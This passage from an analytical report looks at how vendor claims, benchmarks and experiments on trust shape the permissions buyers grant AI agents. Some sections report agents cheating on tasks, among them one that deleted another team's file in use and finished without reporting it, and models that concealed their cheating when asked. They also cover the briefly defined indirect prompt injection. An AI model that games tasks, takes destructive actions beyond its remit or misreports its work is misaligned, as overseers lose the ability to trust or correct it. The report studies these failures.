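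In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. That preference matters to any firm that wants to replace a human approver with a model, because a model that favors AI output may approve mistakes it should catch.

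Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and Epoch's work is harder than processing most refunds. Epoch's method is easier to apply elsewhere than its numbers, because the method starts with what an employer would accept from a person.

### Capable models that cheat

A failed task does limited harm if the agent admits the failure, but it is more dangerous if the agent makes the work look finished. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, records the share of runs in which the agent cheats in each scenario, and averages those shares.

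*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These estimates are rough. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

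Capability and conduct can rank the same two models differently:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index of benchmark scores | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Requirements met on Epoch's own tasks | 82% | 65% |
| Runs with cheating, Gray Swan | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The index alone gives a buyer no basis for choosing between Fable 5.2 and Astra. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for a buyer who reads all the work before using it. Astra's lower cheating rate might matter more for work that nobody reads, if the difference is real and carries over to the buyer's tasks.

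Conduct also includes several separate qualities. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models, but Faisal reports that the Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. A refund agent that opens customers' emails needs that resistance as well as honesty about its own work.

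Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Published scores contain even less information about how bad failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* offers a rough source, a collection of 3,607 complaints about agents that users posted publicly. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them, hard to fix in 17.1%, and irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody verified the complaints, and users can report only what they notice. The collection also doesn't count successful runs, so an organization can't calculate a failure rate from it. The collection does suggest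 that a few failures cause most of the damage, which an average success rate would hide.

### Why a score can be too high

A model may have seen a benchmark's tasks or their answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark made from real bug reports. It gave models only the text of a report, not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on projects in the benchmark but only 53% on projects outside it. Some reports give clues to the file, so a model could do fairly well without memorization, but the drop on projects outside the benchmark is a sign that the models remembered something.

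Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but buyers then can't check whether the tasks resemble their own. Public benchmarks have faults too. In October 2026 Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and it didn't have enough information to judge four others.

Cheating can also raise a score if the automatic check accepts it. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and corrects the results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks of a leading coding benchmark so that a program can reliably detect when a model uses one.

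Vendors also choose which scores to publish. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received the model's results on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic. Few buyers would read that many, so any launch page has to leave most of them out. But with 212 to choose from, even a model that was no better than its rival would come out ahead on about half by luck, and its vendor could fill a launch page with wins. (Anthropic gave METR the long list, which is the opposite of hiding it.)

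A vendor can choose which model variant's scores to publish, as well as which tests to report. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, before releasing its Llama 4 models. If a vendor publishes only the best of 27 noisy scores, that score is probably partly due to luck.

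Independent testers also have to choose tasks, but they have less reason to favor one model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch's overall index, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize rival benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but none of the 11 fields is customer service, so the shop with the refund agent learns little from that result.

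Benchmark scores measure a model together with the software around it, which supplies its tools, stores its notes and controls when it can retry. METR chooses this software for each model after a practice round and adjusts it to remove failures the model didn't cause. That is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but nobody will have made those adjustments for a shop that connects the same model to an old billing tool.

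The software used to run a model can also make comparisons misleading. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, examined a launch chart in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a reasoning test from the ARC Prize organization. OpenAI had used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models on the chart had run under less favorable conditions. MindStudio accepts that the adapter may be fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way. In that case, 99.9% is the score of the product with that feature, and the new model alone may not account for the whole improvement.

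### Scores and real improvement

Benchmark scores still have some value. Models with much higher scores usually do better work, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose over the same period as scores on more artificial tests. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomized trial, gives more direct evidence. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

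The participants were working alongside the model and could correct it, so the trial is better evidence for buying the newer model than for letting it work unattended. Progress on hard tasks also doesn't guarantee that simple misunderstandings have gone away. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved several that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, which are common in documents like refund policies.

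Benchmark scores rank models that are far apart more reliably than close ones, as the 17-point gap between two models with similar index scores shows. They are even less reliable for setting a threshold. The shop can't determine from any published benchmark when its own agent has passed the 5% break-even point, so it needs a trial on its own refunds.

It is also unclear how many buyers use scores to decide what permissions to give agents. Scores do reach them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes businesspeople, researchers and engineers reposting METR's chart on social media. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the Gray Swan results on TechRadar's site for business readers within days of the launch. But evidence that seeing or sharing scores leads buyers to change their approval rules is hard to find.

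## Experiments on how product descriptions change reliance

To learn whether a description changes behavior, researchers have to keep the product the same and vary only what they tell people about it. The clearest experiments of this kind concern driver assistance in cars. Researchers can give drivers one of two true descriptions of the same car and use a camera to record how closely each driver supervises it.

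### One car, two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, put 90 drivers in the same 2018 Cadillac with its logos covered. Its assistance system, sold as Super Cruise, steers, accelerates and brakes on certain highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over without notice because the system can't handle many common hazards. None of the 90 had driven a car with such a system.

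The researchers assigned the drivers at random to one of two sets of training materials. One set called the system DriveAssist and emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other called it AutonoDrive and emphasized what it could do and how much work it saved. Neither set contained anything false or left out important safety information. Each set came as a booklet, a video or a live demonstration on the road, which made six groups. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands on her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and the energetic narrator read the limitations quickly and in a flat tone. Everyone answered a questionnaire after the training, drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat, and then answered another questionnaire.

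Before the drive, participants read about eight scenarios, including one with a deer walking toward their lane. In each, the AutonoDrive drivers were more confident than the DriveAssist drivers that the car would avoid a collision, though in most of them the system was unlikely to do so by itself. All the materials explained that the car detects other vehicles only in front of it. On questions about vehicles behind and to the sides, 80% to 100% of each DriveAssist group answered correctly, compared with 27% to 80% of each AutonoDrive group. The AutonoDrive drivers were also more willing to eat or hold a phone to their ear while the system was on.

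Yet 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times. Drivers who received the AutonoDrive materials learned this rule but still overestimated what the car could do. Vendors of AI agents often rely on a similar rule. Microsoft's advice to monitor Cowork's results closely could reach every user without correcting their beliefs about what Cowork can handle.

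The two groups also behaved differently on the road:

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Knew after the drive that the car doesn't detect vehicles beside it | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

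The first two rows measure confidence, not misuse, because the system allows hands-free driving. The description affected how people supervised the system but not how much they used it. Both groups kept it on for 92% to 93% of the drive, though the researcher had asked them to use it as much as they comfortably could.

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Near the end of the eastbound stretch, the car handed control back to the driver without warning. Singer and Jenness tested whether the description affected the chance of taking more than four seconds to respond, and found no significant effect (p = 0.22). The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened some of the longest delays. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), the charity that published the study, says in a fact sheet that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to respond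 very slowly, but doesn't mention the nonsignificant result. The experiment was probably too small to settle whether the description made drivers slower to take over.

The form of the training also affected how much drivers relied on the system. Those who had watched a live demonstration kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet and 49% for the video, and they were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. Their extra confidence had some basis, because they had seen the system work for several miles before they drove. But the demonstration took place in ordinary highway driving, so they hadn't seen how the car would respond to a deer.

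### What experience corrected

Half an hour of driving did not correct the misleading description's effect on the AutonoDrive drivers, whose answers barely changed. The DriveAssist drivers, meanwhile, became significantly more confident in five of the eight collision scenarios. After the drive, the groups differed significantly in only three scenarios, but the gap had narrowed mostly because the cautious DriveAssist group moved toward the overconfident AutonoDrive group.

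The same thing happened with a question about curves. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% of them believed it. Nothing on the route had tested this belief, and Singer and Jenness suspect that a pleasant drive had improved the drivers' opinion of the system as a whole.

In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), 51 people read a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. They then took three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system converged on the truth, and those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting it least. In a later study, 15 drivers each made ten trips on real roads. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

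Together, these results suggest that people correct their beliefs about a claim only where their experience tests it. A shop whose refund agent handles a month of ordinary returns learns a lot about how the agent handles those returns, but almost nothing about how it would respond to a skilled fraudster. The good month may still make everyone at the shop less worried about fraud.

### Crashes in a simulator, and a survey about names

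The Cadillac study measured beliefs and posture but couldn't include crashes. A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness also discuss, was able to include them. Forty people rode in a simulated car that could drive itself under some conditions and ask them to take over. Some had read introductory material that promoted trust in the car, and the others had read material that lowered it. During a 17-minute trip, the group that read the trust-promoting material spent less time watching the road and more time on another task. When the car met an obstacle it couldn't handle, they took over more than a second later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

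With two groups of 20, all six collisions would fall in the same group by chance only about 2% of the time. This is the best evidence that a description can change outcomes as well as beliefs. But the study was small, the emergency was simulated, and the material was written specifically to raise or lower trust. Comparing enthusiastic material with neutral material would probably have shown a smaller difference.

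Neither experiment can isolate the effect of a name. The AutonoDrive name also came with a smiling driver and a lively narrator. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) comes closer with a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard the names of two driver assistance systems, picked at random from five, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on. The survey didn't mention car brands or describe what the systems did.

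In a survey by IIHS, an American road safety institute, Tesla's name "Autopilot" produced the riskiest answers for every activity. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with at most 33% for any other name, and 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the others (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

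Tesla, whose marketing later led to legal rulings, objected that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" or of people who had used Autopilot. The company added that it gives owners clear guidance and warnings in the car (Digital Trends, *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*). Tesla is right about the sample, and Teoh acknowledges that few respondents had used systems like these. The survey still shows what people infer before they have any experience, which is the position of a firm choosing its first agent, but it can't show how owners drive. A more serious problem is that many respondents had presumably heard of Autopilot, so some of the effect may come from years of news about Tesla and not from the word itself.

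The survey also shows under-reliance on Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, because it monitors their eyes instead. No more than a third of the people who heard its name thought hands-free driving would be safe. The plainer name made people more cautious than "Autopilot" did, but no better informed about the system.

### When the product is an AI assistant

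Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent experiment with language models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people online and gave each person one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. First, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model than the one they were using, and the rest saw a page for a worse one.

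Before using the model, people who had seen it oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had seen it undersold rated it at 4.79. They then used the model to generate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the gap in ratings was smaller but still there. The descriptions swayed frequent chatbot users just as much as other people. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not on how it was described.

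On the acronym task, people with an oversold model also submitted answers closer to the model's own wording (0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17). This suggests greater reliance, but some of the difference may come from the models themselves. A model can only be oversold if a better one exists, so people in that group were mostly using weaker models. The ratings before use don't have this problem, because nobody had tried the model yet.

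More general messages can affect reliance too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In both studies (470 and 604 participants), the companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. In the second study, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A vendor that calls its agent a digital colleague may therefore influence how carefully people read its output, though Chen and colleagues did not test vendor advertisements or agents.

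*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people's belief in an AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they handed a decision to it, and that the AI's actual accuracy mattered less. This supports the idea that beliefs about an AI influence delegation. But these beliefs developed as people worked with the system, so the result can't show that a vendor's claim would have had the same effect.

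### A result on the other side

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found much less. In July 2026 they had 270 Reddit users install a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a discussion of vaccines. Some users saw one function, a summary of the post, and others saw three: a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output.

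Users who saw three functions agreed more strongly that the assistant could do many things, but they did not reliably place more trust in its ability, its honesty or its concern for their interests. Inattention can't explain the lack of a reliable effect on trust, because 96% of these users noticed that there was more than one function. They rated the assistant as slightly more intelligent, but the study tested so many outcomes that this could easily have been chance. The explanation had no reliable effect on any outcome.

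So people don't automatically trust an assistant more when they're told it does more. That counts against the simple argument that any impressive claim widens permissions. The result probably differs from the other experiments partly because a list of functions describes breadth, while AutonoDrive and the oversold model pages implied quality. The assistant on Reddit also took no actions, so users had nothing to delegate. The estimated effect on trust in its ability was positive, but too small to distinguish from zero with 270 people. A vendor that adds ten integrations to its refund agent's product page may gain little trust from them, but Mao and colleagues didn't test the effect of calling an agent autonomous.

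### Experiments that measure permission

Studies of agents examine what people will let the system do, which is closer to the deployer's question. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit.

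Their trust depended on the task. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5 after the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 after the other four, even though choosing the wrong assignment file could have lost them a grade. The students could check the file before submitting it, but an email goes to someone else and can't be recalled. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

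The study didn't vary a vendor's claims, and the students reported preferences instead of choosing settings. But the agent's reputation was the same for all five tasks, so it can't explain why the students wanted approval for only one. If firms think the same way, a bold claim might make a shop more willing to let its agent look up orders unsupervised but have much less effect on who approves payments.

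*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) did measure permissions, using imagined situations. About 200 people decided whether an assistant could share particular pieces of their data always, once or never. They chose "always share" in 55.6% of entertainment cases but only 22.2% of financial ones. In five of the 20 questions, the researchers had the assistant ask for data it didn't need. On those questions, 25.6% of people never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the rest. Part of that difference may arise because five questions give people fewer chances to choose any given answer. The better evidence that people restrict an agent when they see it overreach is that the proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% on the other questions to 21.2% on these five, despite the fewer chances.

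The design of the approval step also affects how much overreach is blocked, even when the wording stays the same. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), all participants read the same descriptions of 18 actions that an assistant took over one simulated day. Some people approved each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The experiment had 113 participants, according to a summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

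No published experiment appears to vary a vendor's claim and then measure the permissions people grant. Researchers could give administrators the same refund agent, the same documentation and either a cautious or a bold product page, then ask them to set the amount above which a person must approve a refund. This wouldn't be hard to design, but finding enough administrators would be difficult. If 40% of those who saw the cautious page let the agent act alone, and 50% of those who saw the bold page did, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs it, researchers have to infer any effect from studies of how claims change beliefs or attention and studies of how other factors change permissions.

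### Whether the results apply to firms

Most participants in these experiments were deciding for themselves, usually within an hour of first seeing the product. Firms differ in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

The experiments give only modest support to the argument that professional buyers should be harder to impress because they compare products for a living and have heard many promises. Familiarity with chatbots didn't protect people in the study by Morabito and colleagues. Mao and colleagues found, in an exploratory analysis, that people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the list of functions. In the Cadillac study, 42% of the AutonoDrive drivers thought the name oversold the system, yet the group still overestimated it. The researchers don't say whether the same drivers did both. None of the people in these studies had a purchasing department's training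 or incentives, so the experiments don't show whether real expertise would help.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these 107, 57.0% said they were more willing to approve requests from a tool or vendor they trusted, whether that trust came from experience or reputation. More respondents said they were more willing to approve requests in a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%) or when the access had clear limits (81.3%). Only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

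The survey item behind the 57.0% figure combined experience with reputation, so the figure is weak evidence that vendors' claims widen permissions. A developer who trusts a coding agent after a year of good results would have ticked the same box as one who had only read the launch page. The answers are also self-reported, and few people would say that a name sways them.

Several people usually have a say in a firm's decision. Suppose an exaggerated claim has a 30% chance of convincing any one reviewer, and the agent needs approval from three. If they judge independently, the chance that the claim convinces all three is 2.7%. If two of them rely on the first one's summary of the vendor's presentation, the chance rises to 30%. A security team that runs its own test therefore adds much more protection than a committee that watched the same demonstration.

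Contracts like Salesforce's also give firms a reason to read the documentation, which may lead a cautious firm to set a low refund limit whatever its executives believe. But the description's emphasis influenced the AutonoDrive drivers even though they were also given accurate information about the car's limitations and risked their own safety by misjudging it.

Firms get far more feedback than the drivers did. A shop that processes a thousand refunds a month could find out within weeks whether its agent is as good as advertised, as long as someone checks the refunds. If the vendor's claim persuades the shop not to check from the start, the shop loses the feedback that would have corrected the claim. Checking can also decline over time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests. So the higher use of auto-approve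 among experienced Claude Code users could reflect well-founded trust, declining attention or both.

The main reason to expect a stronger effect in firms is that the buyer and the user may be different people. In the car, the person who had read the description was also watching the road and could put a hand back on the wheel when something looked wrong. In a company, an executive may see the presentation, an administrator set the approval rule, and a clerk hear from the customer who never received a refund. The executive may never learn about the clerk's problem, and the administrator may hear that the agent "handles refunds by itself" without the original claim's qualifications. Overconfidence can also last longer in a company than in a driver, who loses it at the next scare, because the approval rule applies to every refund until someone changes it.

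## How a claim turns into permissions

A vendor's claim usually passes through several people before an agent gets access to anything. In a large firm, an executive sets a goal, procurement staff compare vendors, a security team reviews the connection to the firm's systems, an administrator grants credentials, and a user chooses how often the agent must ask. In a small shop, one person may do all of this. Different claims matter at each step:

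| Step | Claims that matter most | Who could check them | Who bears the loss if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive sets a goal | Promises of autonomy, success stories | Finance staff, by asking other customers what they saved | Departments that planned around the savings |
| Procurement compares vendors | Benchmark scores, demonstrations | Technical staff, using samples of the firm's own work | The team that has to use the product |
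| Security reviews the connection | Safety assurances | Security staff, in a test account | The firm, and customers whose data leaks |
| An administrator grants credentials | The vendor's list of permissions the product needs | The administrator, from documentation and logs | Whoever owns the connected systems |
| A user chooses how often to be asked | Assurances that the agent can work unattended | The user, by reading what the agent did | The firm, and anyone the action affects |

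Firms don't always follow this order. In *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase*, Barry interviews Chris Camacho, co-founder of Abstract, who describes business managers bringing in agents for speed and security teams finding out once the agent already has access. Camacho has also seen purchases in which the IT department assumed the business manager had vetted the vendor, while the manager assumed IT had dealt with access. As a result, nobody checked the vendor's claim. This is one executive's experience, so it shows how the process can fail but not how often.

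A formal questionnaire may not help much. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people at AI vendors and public agencies and reviewed 39 completed copies of a fact sheet that American state and local governments ask vendors to fill in. Vendors often treated answering its 23 open-ended questions as marketing or as a low-risk chore. The coalition of governments behind the fact sheet mainly checks whether the answers are complete and leaves each agency to judge their accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation with a vendor.

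*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, describes how public bodies can acquire AI through low-cost purchases or subscriptions that bypass oversight. The product may then gain AI features without anyone starting a new review.

### The decision rule

Suppose an agent's unattended action succeeds with probability *p*. Compared with having a careful person approve it, the action gains *g* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. The average gain per action is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so granting autonomy is better on average when *p* is greater than *L*/(*g* + *L*).

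Take an invented refund agent that saves $20 of staff time on each correct refund. Most of its refunds are small, but its credentials let it pay out any amount, and a mistake costs $5,000. The threshold is then 99.6%. If the shop limits the credentials to $500, so that a mistake costs at most that much, the threshold falls to 96.2%. The vendor claims a success rate of 99.8%, but the true rate is 98%:

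| Loss from a mistake | Success rate needed | Average gain at the claimed 99.8% | Average gain at the true 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 99.6% | +$9.96 | −$80.40 |
| $500 | 96.2% | +$18.96 | +$9.60 |

(The earlier refund example follows the same rule, with *g* = $3 and *L* = $57, because the shop saves the $3 check even when the $60 mistake happens.)

With the wide credentials, an exaggeration of less than two percentage points turns an expected gain of about $10 into a loss of about $80. With the narrow ones, the shop would let the agent act alone at either rate, so it doesn't need to know whether the vendor is telling the truth. More generally, a claim changes the decision only if it moves the buyer's estimate of *p* across the threshold.

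Narrowing access reduces the savings, because a person again has to handle refunds above $500. The 98% agent could lose almost half its savings and still be worth using, because at a $500 loss it breaks even when *g* is about $10.20. Some vendors build narrower access into the product. Barry quotes the chief executive of Cleric, whose engineering agent can only read, as saying that this "limits the blast radius to zero". A read-only agent can't delete a database, but it might still leak confidential data, so "zero" is an overstatement.

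The rule also gives different answers to different people in the same firm. Suppose the department that sets the agent's autonomy keeps the full $20 saving but pays only a tenth of any loss, and other budgets cover the rest. A $5,000 mistake then costs the department $500, so it gains $9.60 per action from the 98% agent while the firm as a whole loses $80.40. Correcting the vendor's claim wouldn't change the department's choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from approving its output, which would remove part of this problem.

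### Acting, asking and refusing

The rule so far offers only two choices, but an agent can also act on some cases and ask about others. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), classic research on interfaces that share control between people and software compares the expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing.

*CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar calculation to robots, which can carry out a command, ask about it or refuse. In one set of penalties, an unnecessary question has a penalty of 1 unit, and carrying out an unsafe command has a penalty 18 units higher than asking about it. If the command must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the estimated probability that it is clear is above 94.7%.

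This only works if the robot's confidence is accurate. The same is true of a refund agent, and a vendor's average success rate doesn't show whether its agent asks about the right cases.

A mixture of acting and asking also works best when errors lead to further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If errors do spread, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80% of that cost. The model is conceptual and its numbers depend on an assumption about how fast errors spread, but it shows how quickly the right amount of autonomy can fall as expected harm rises.

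Practitioners often use cruder rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to send an action to a person if its chance of success is too low, it is irreversible, or it exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions don't depend on *p*, so a firm can apply them without deciding how much of the vendor's claim to believe.

### What the seller knows and the buyer doesn't

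Before a trial, the obvious source for *p* is the vendor. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that trade can collapse when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. In its model of used cars, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so a sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. The same problem arises at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

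The market for AI agents hasn't collapsed like this. Buyers can try an agent before giving it real authority, and while the vendor knows more about the agent, the shop knows more about its own refund policy, its old billing tool and the tricks its customers try. Neither side knows *p* for this shop until the agent has worked there.

A weaker version of the problem remains. Akerlof argued that when buyers judge products by the market average, the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A vendor that spends heavily to raise its agent's success rate from 98% to 99.8% may not be able to charge for the improvement if a competitor can simply claim the same rate.

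Making an unverifiable claim costs the two vendors the same, which is almost nothing unless a court or regulator intervenes later, so the claim tells buyers little. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, draws on Michael Spence's work to explain that a signal can succeed only if its cost differs sufficiently between senders.

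A warranty can meet that condition. Suppose two vendors each charge $15 per action and promise to pay the full $5,000 for every mistake. Over 1,000 actions, each takes in $15,000. The vendor of the 99.8% agent pays for two mistakes, or $10,000, and makes money. The vendor of the 98% agent pays for 20, or $100,000, and would soon go out of business. The second vendor can't afford to match the first one's warranty, even though it can copy the product page. The offer is therefore evidence about *p*, and it also shifts the loss to the vendor.

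The warranty has to cover the loss that worries the buyer. A promise to return a $15 fee would cost the weaker vendor only $300 per 1,000 actions, so both vendors could afford to make it. A full warranty would give the shop little reason to restrict the agent's credentials, because the shop would bear none of the loss. Vendors would presumably want to set conditions on access before agreeing to pay, and the two sides could still argue over whether the agent or a vague refund policy was at fault.

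Verified information could help buyers even without a warranty. If disclosure is free and buyers can check it, good vendors have a reason to publish their results, and buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often works only partially, because sellers can highlight favorable benchmarks and say less about limitations.

In an experiment on how people cope with a market of good and bad AIs, 330 participants made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time, and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Some participants saw only the AIs' names, while others also saw accuracy scores. All the good AIs had high scores, but so did a third of the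 bad ones.

The chance that an AI with a high score was good therefore depended on how many bad AIs were in the pool. It was 87.5% with three bad AIs and 25% with nine. If Gartner is even roughly right about agent washing, buyers should consider what share of the AI agents on the market can do what their vendors claim before giving much weight to any one claim.

Without scores, people delegated too little when bad AIs were rare and too much when they were common. The scores helped people choose better AIs, and people earned more with them when three or six of the ten AIs were bad. But the scores didn't change how often people delegated. Even people who could identify a good AI every time kept about 42% of the decisions for themselves.

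In the experiment, information about quality changed which AI people used but hardly changed how much they delegated. This is some evidence that better-looking products don't automatically get more autonomy. Vendors' claims might similarly affect which vendor wins a firm's contract but not whether its agent can issue refunds alone. The experiment can't settle that, because participants weren't buying for a firm and the scores came from the researchers, so nobody had to allow for a salesperson's exaggeration.

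### Repeat business and reputation

A vendor that wants customers to renew has a reason to be honest even when no warranty forces it to pay. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined how reputation can make sellers keep their promises without outside enforcement. In their model, as Rasmusen (1989) summarizes it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers maintain quality to protect the profits they expect from future prices above marginal cost. Akerlof makes the related point that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less.

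This should work fairly well for AI agents that do the same visible task many times. A shop with 1,000 refunds a month would see about 20 mistakes from the 98% agent instead of the two it expected from the vendor's claim. It would complain within weeks and might not renew. A firm that uses the same agent for ten payments a month would wait five months, on average, for its first mistake, and by then it may have renewed its subscription.

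Reputation is weakest as a check on rare disasters and unnoticed mistakes, which are the failures that matter most when an agent works unattended. It also takes time to build, while vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year. Customers who have connected an agent to many systems may find it expensive to leave the vendor. Barry points out that after a serious failure the vendor loses a contract, while the customer loses data and may face regulators. The risk of losing a contract may not be enough to make the vendor guard against the customer's much larger loss.

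### Wide permissions without a persuasive claim

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater trust reduces the need for precautions. But firms can end up with fewer precautions even when nobody's trust has changed.

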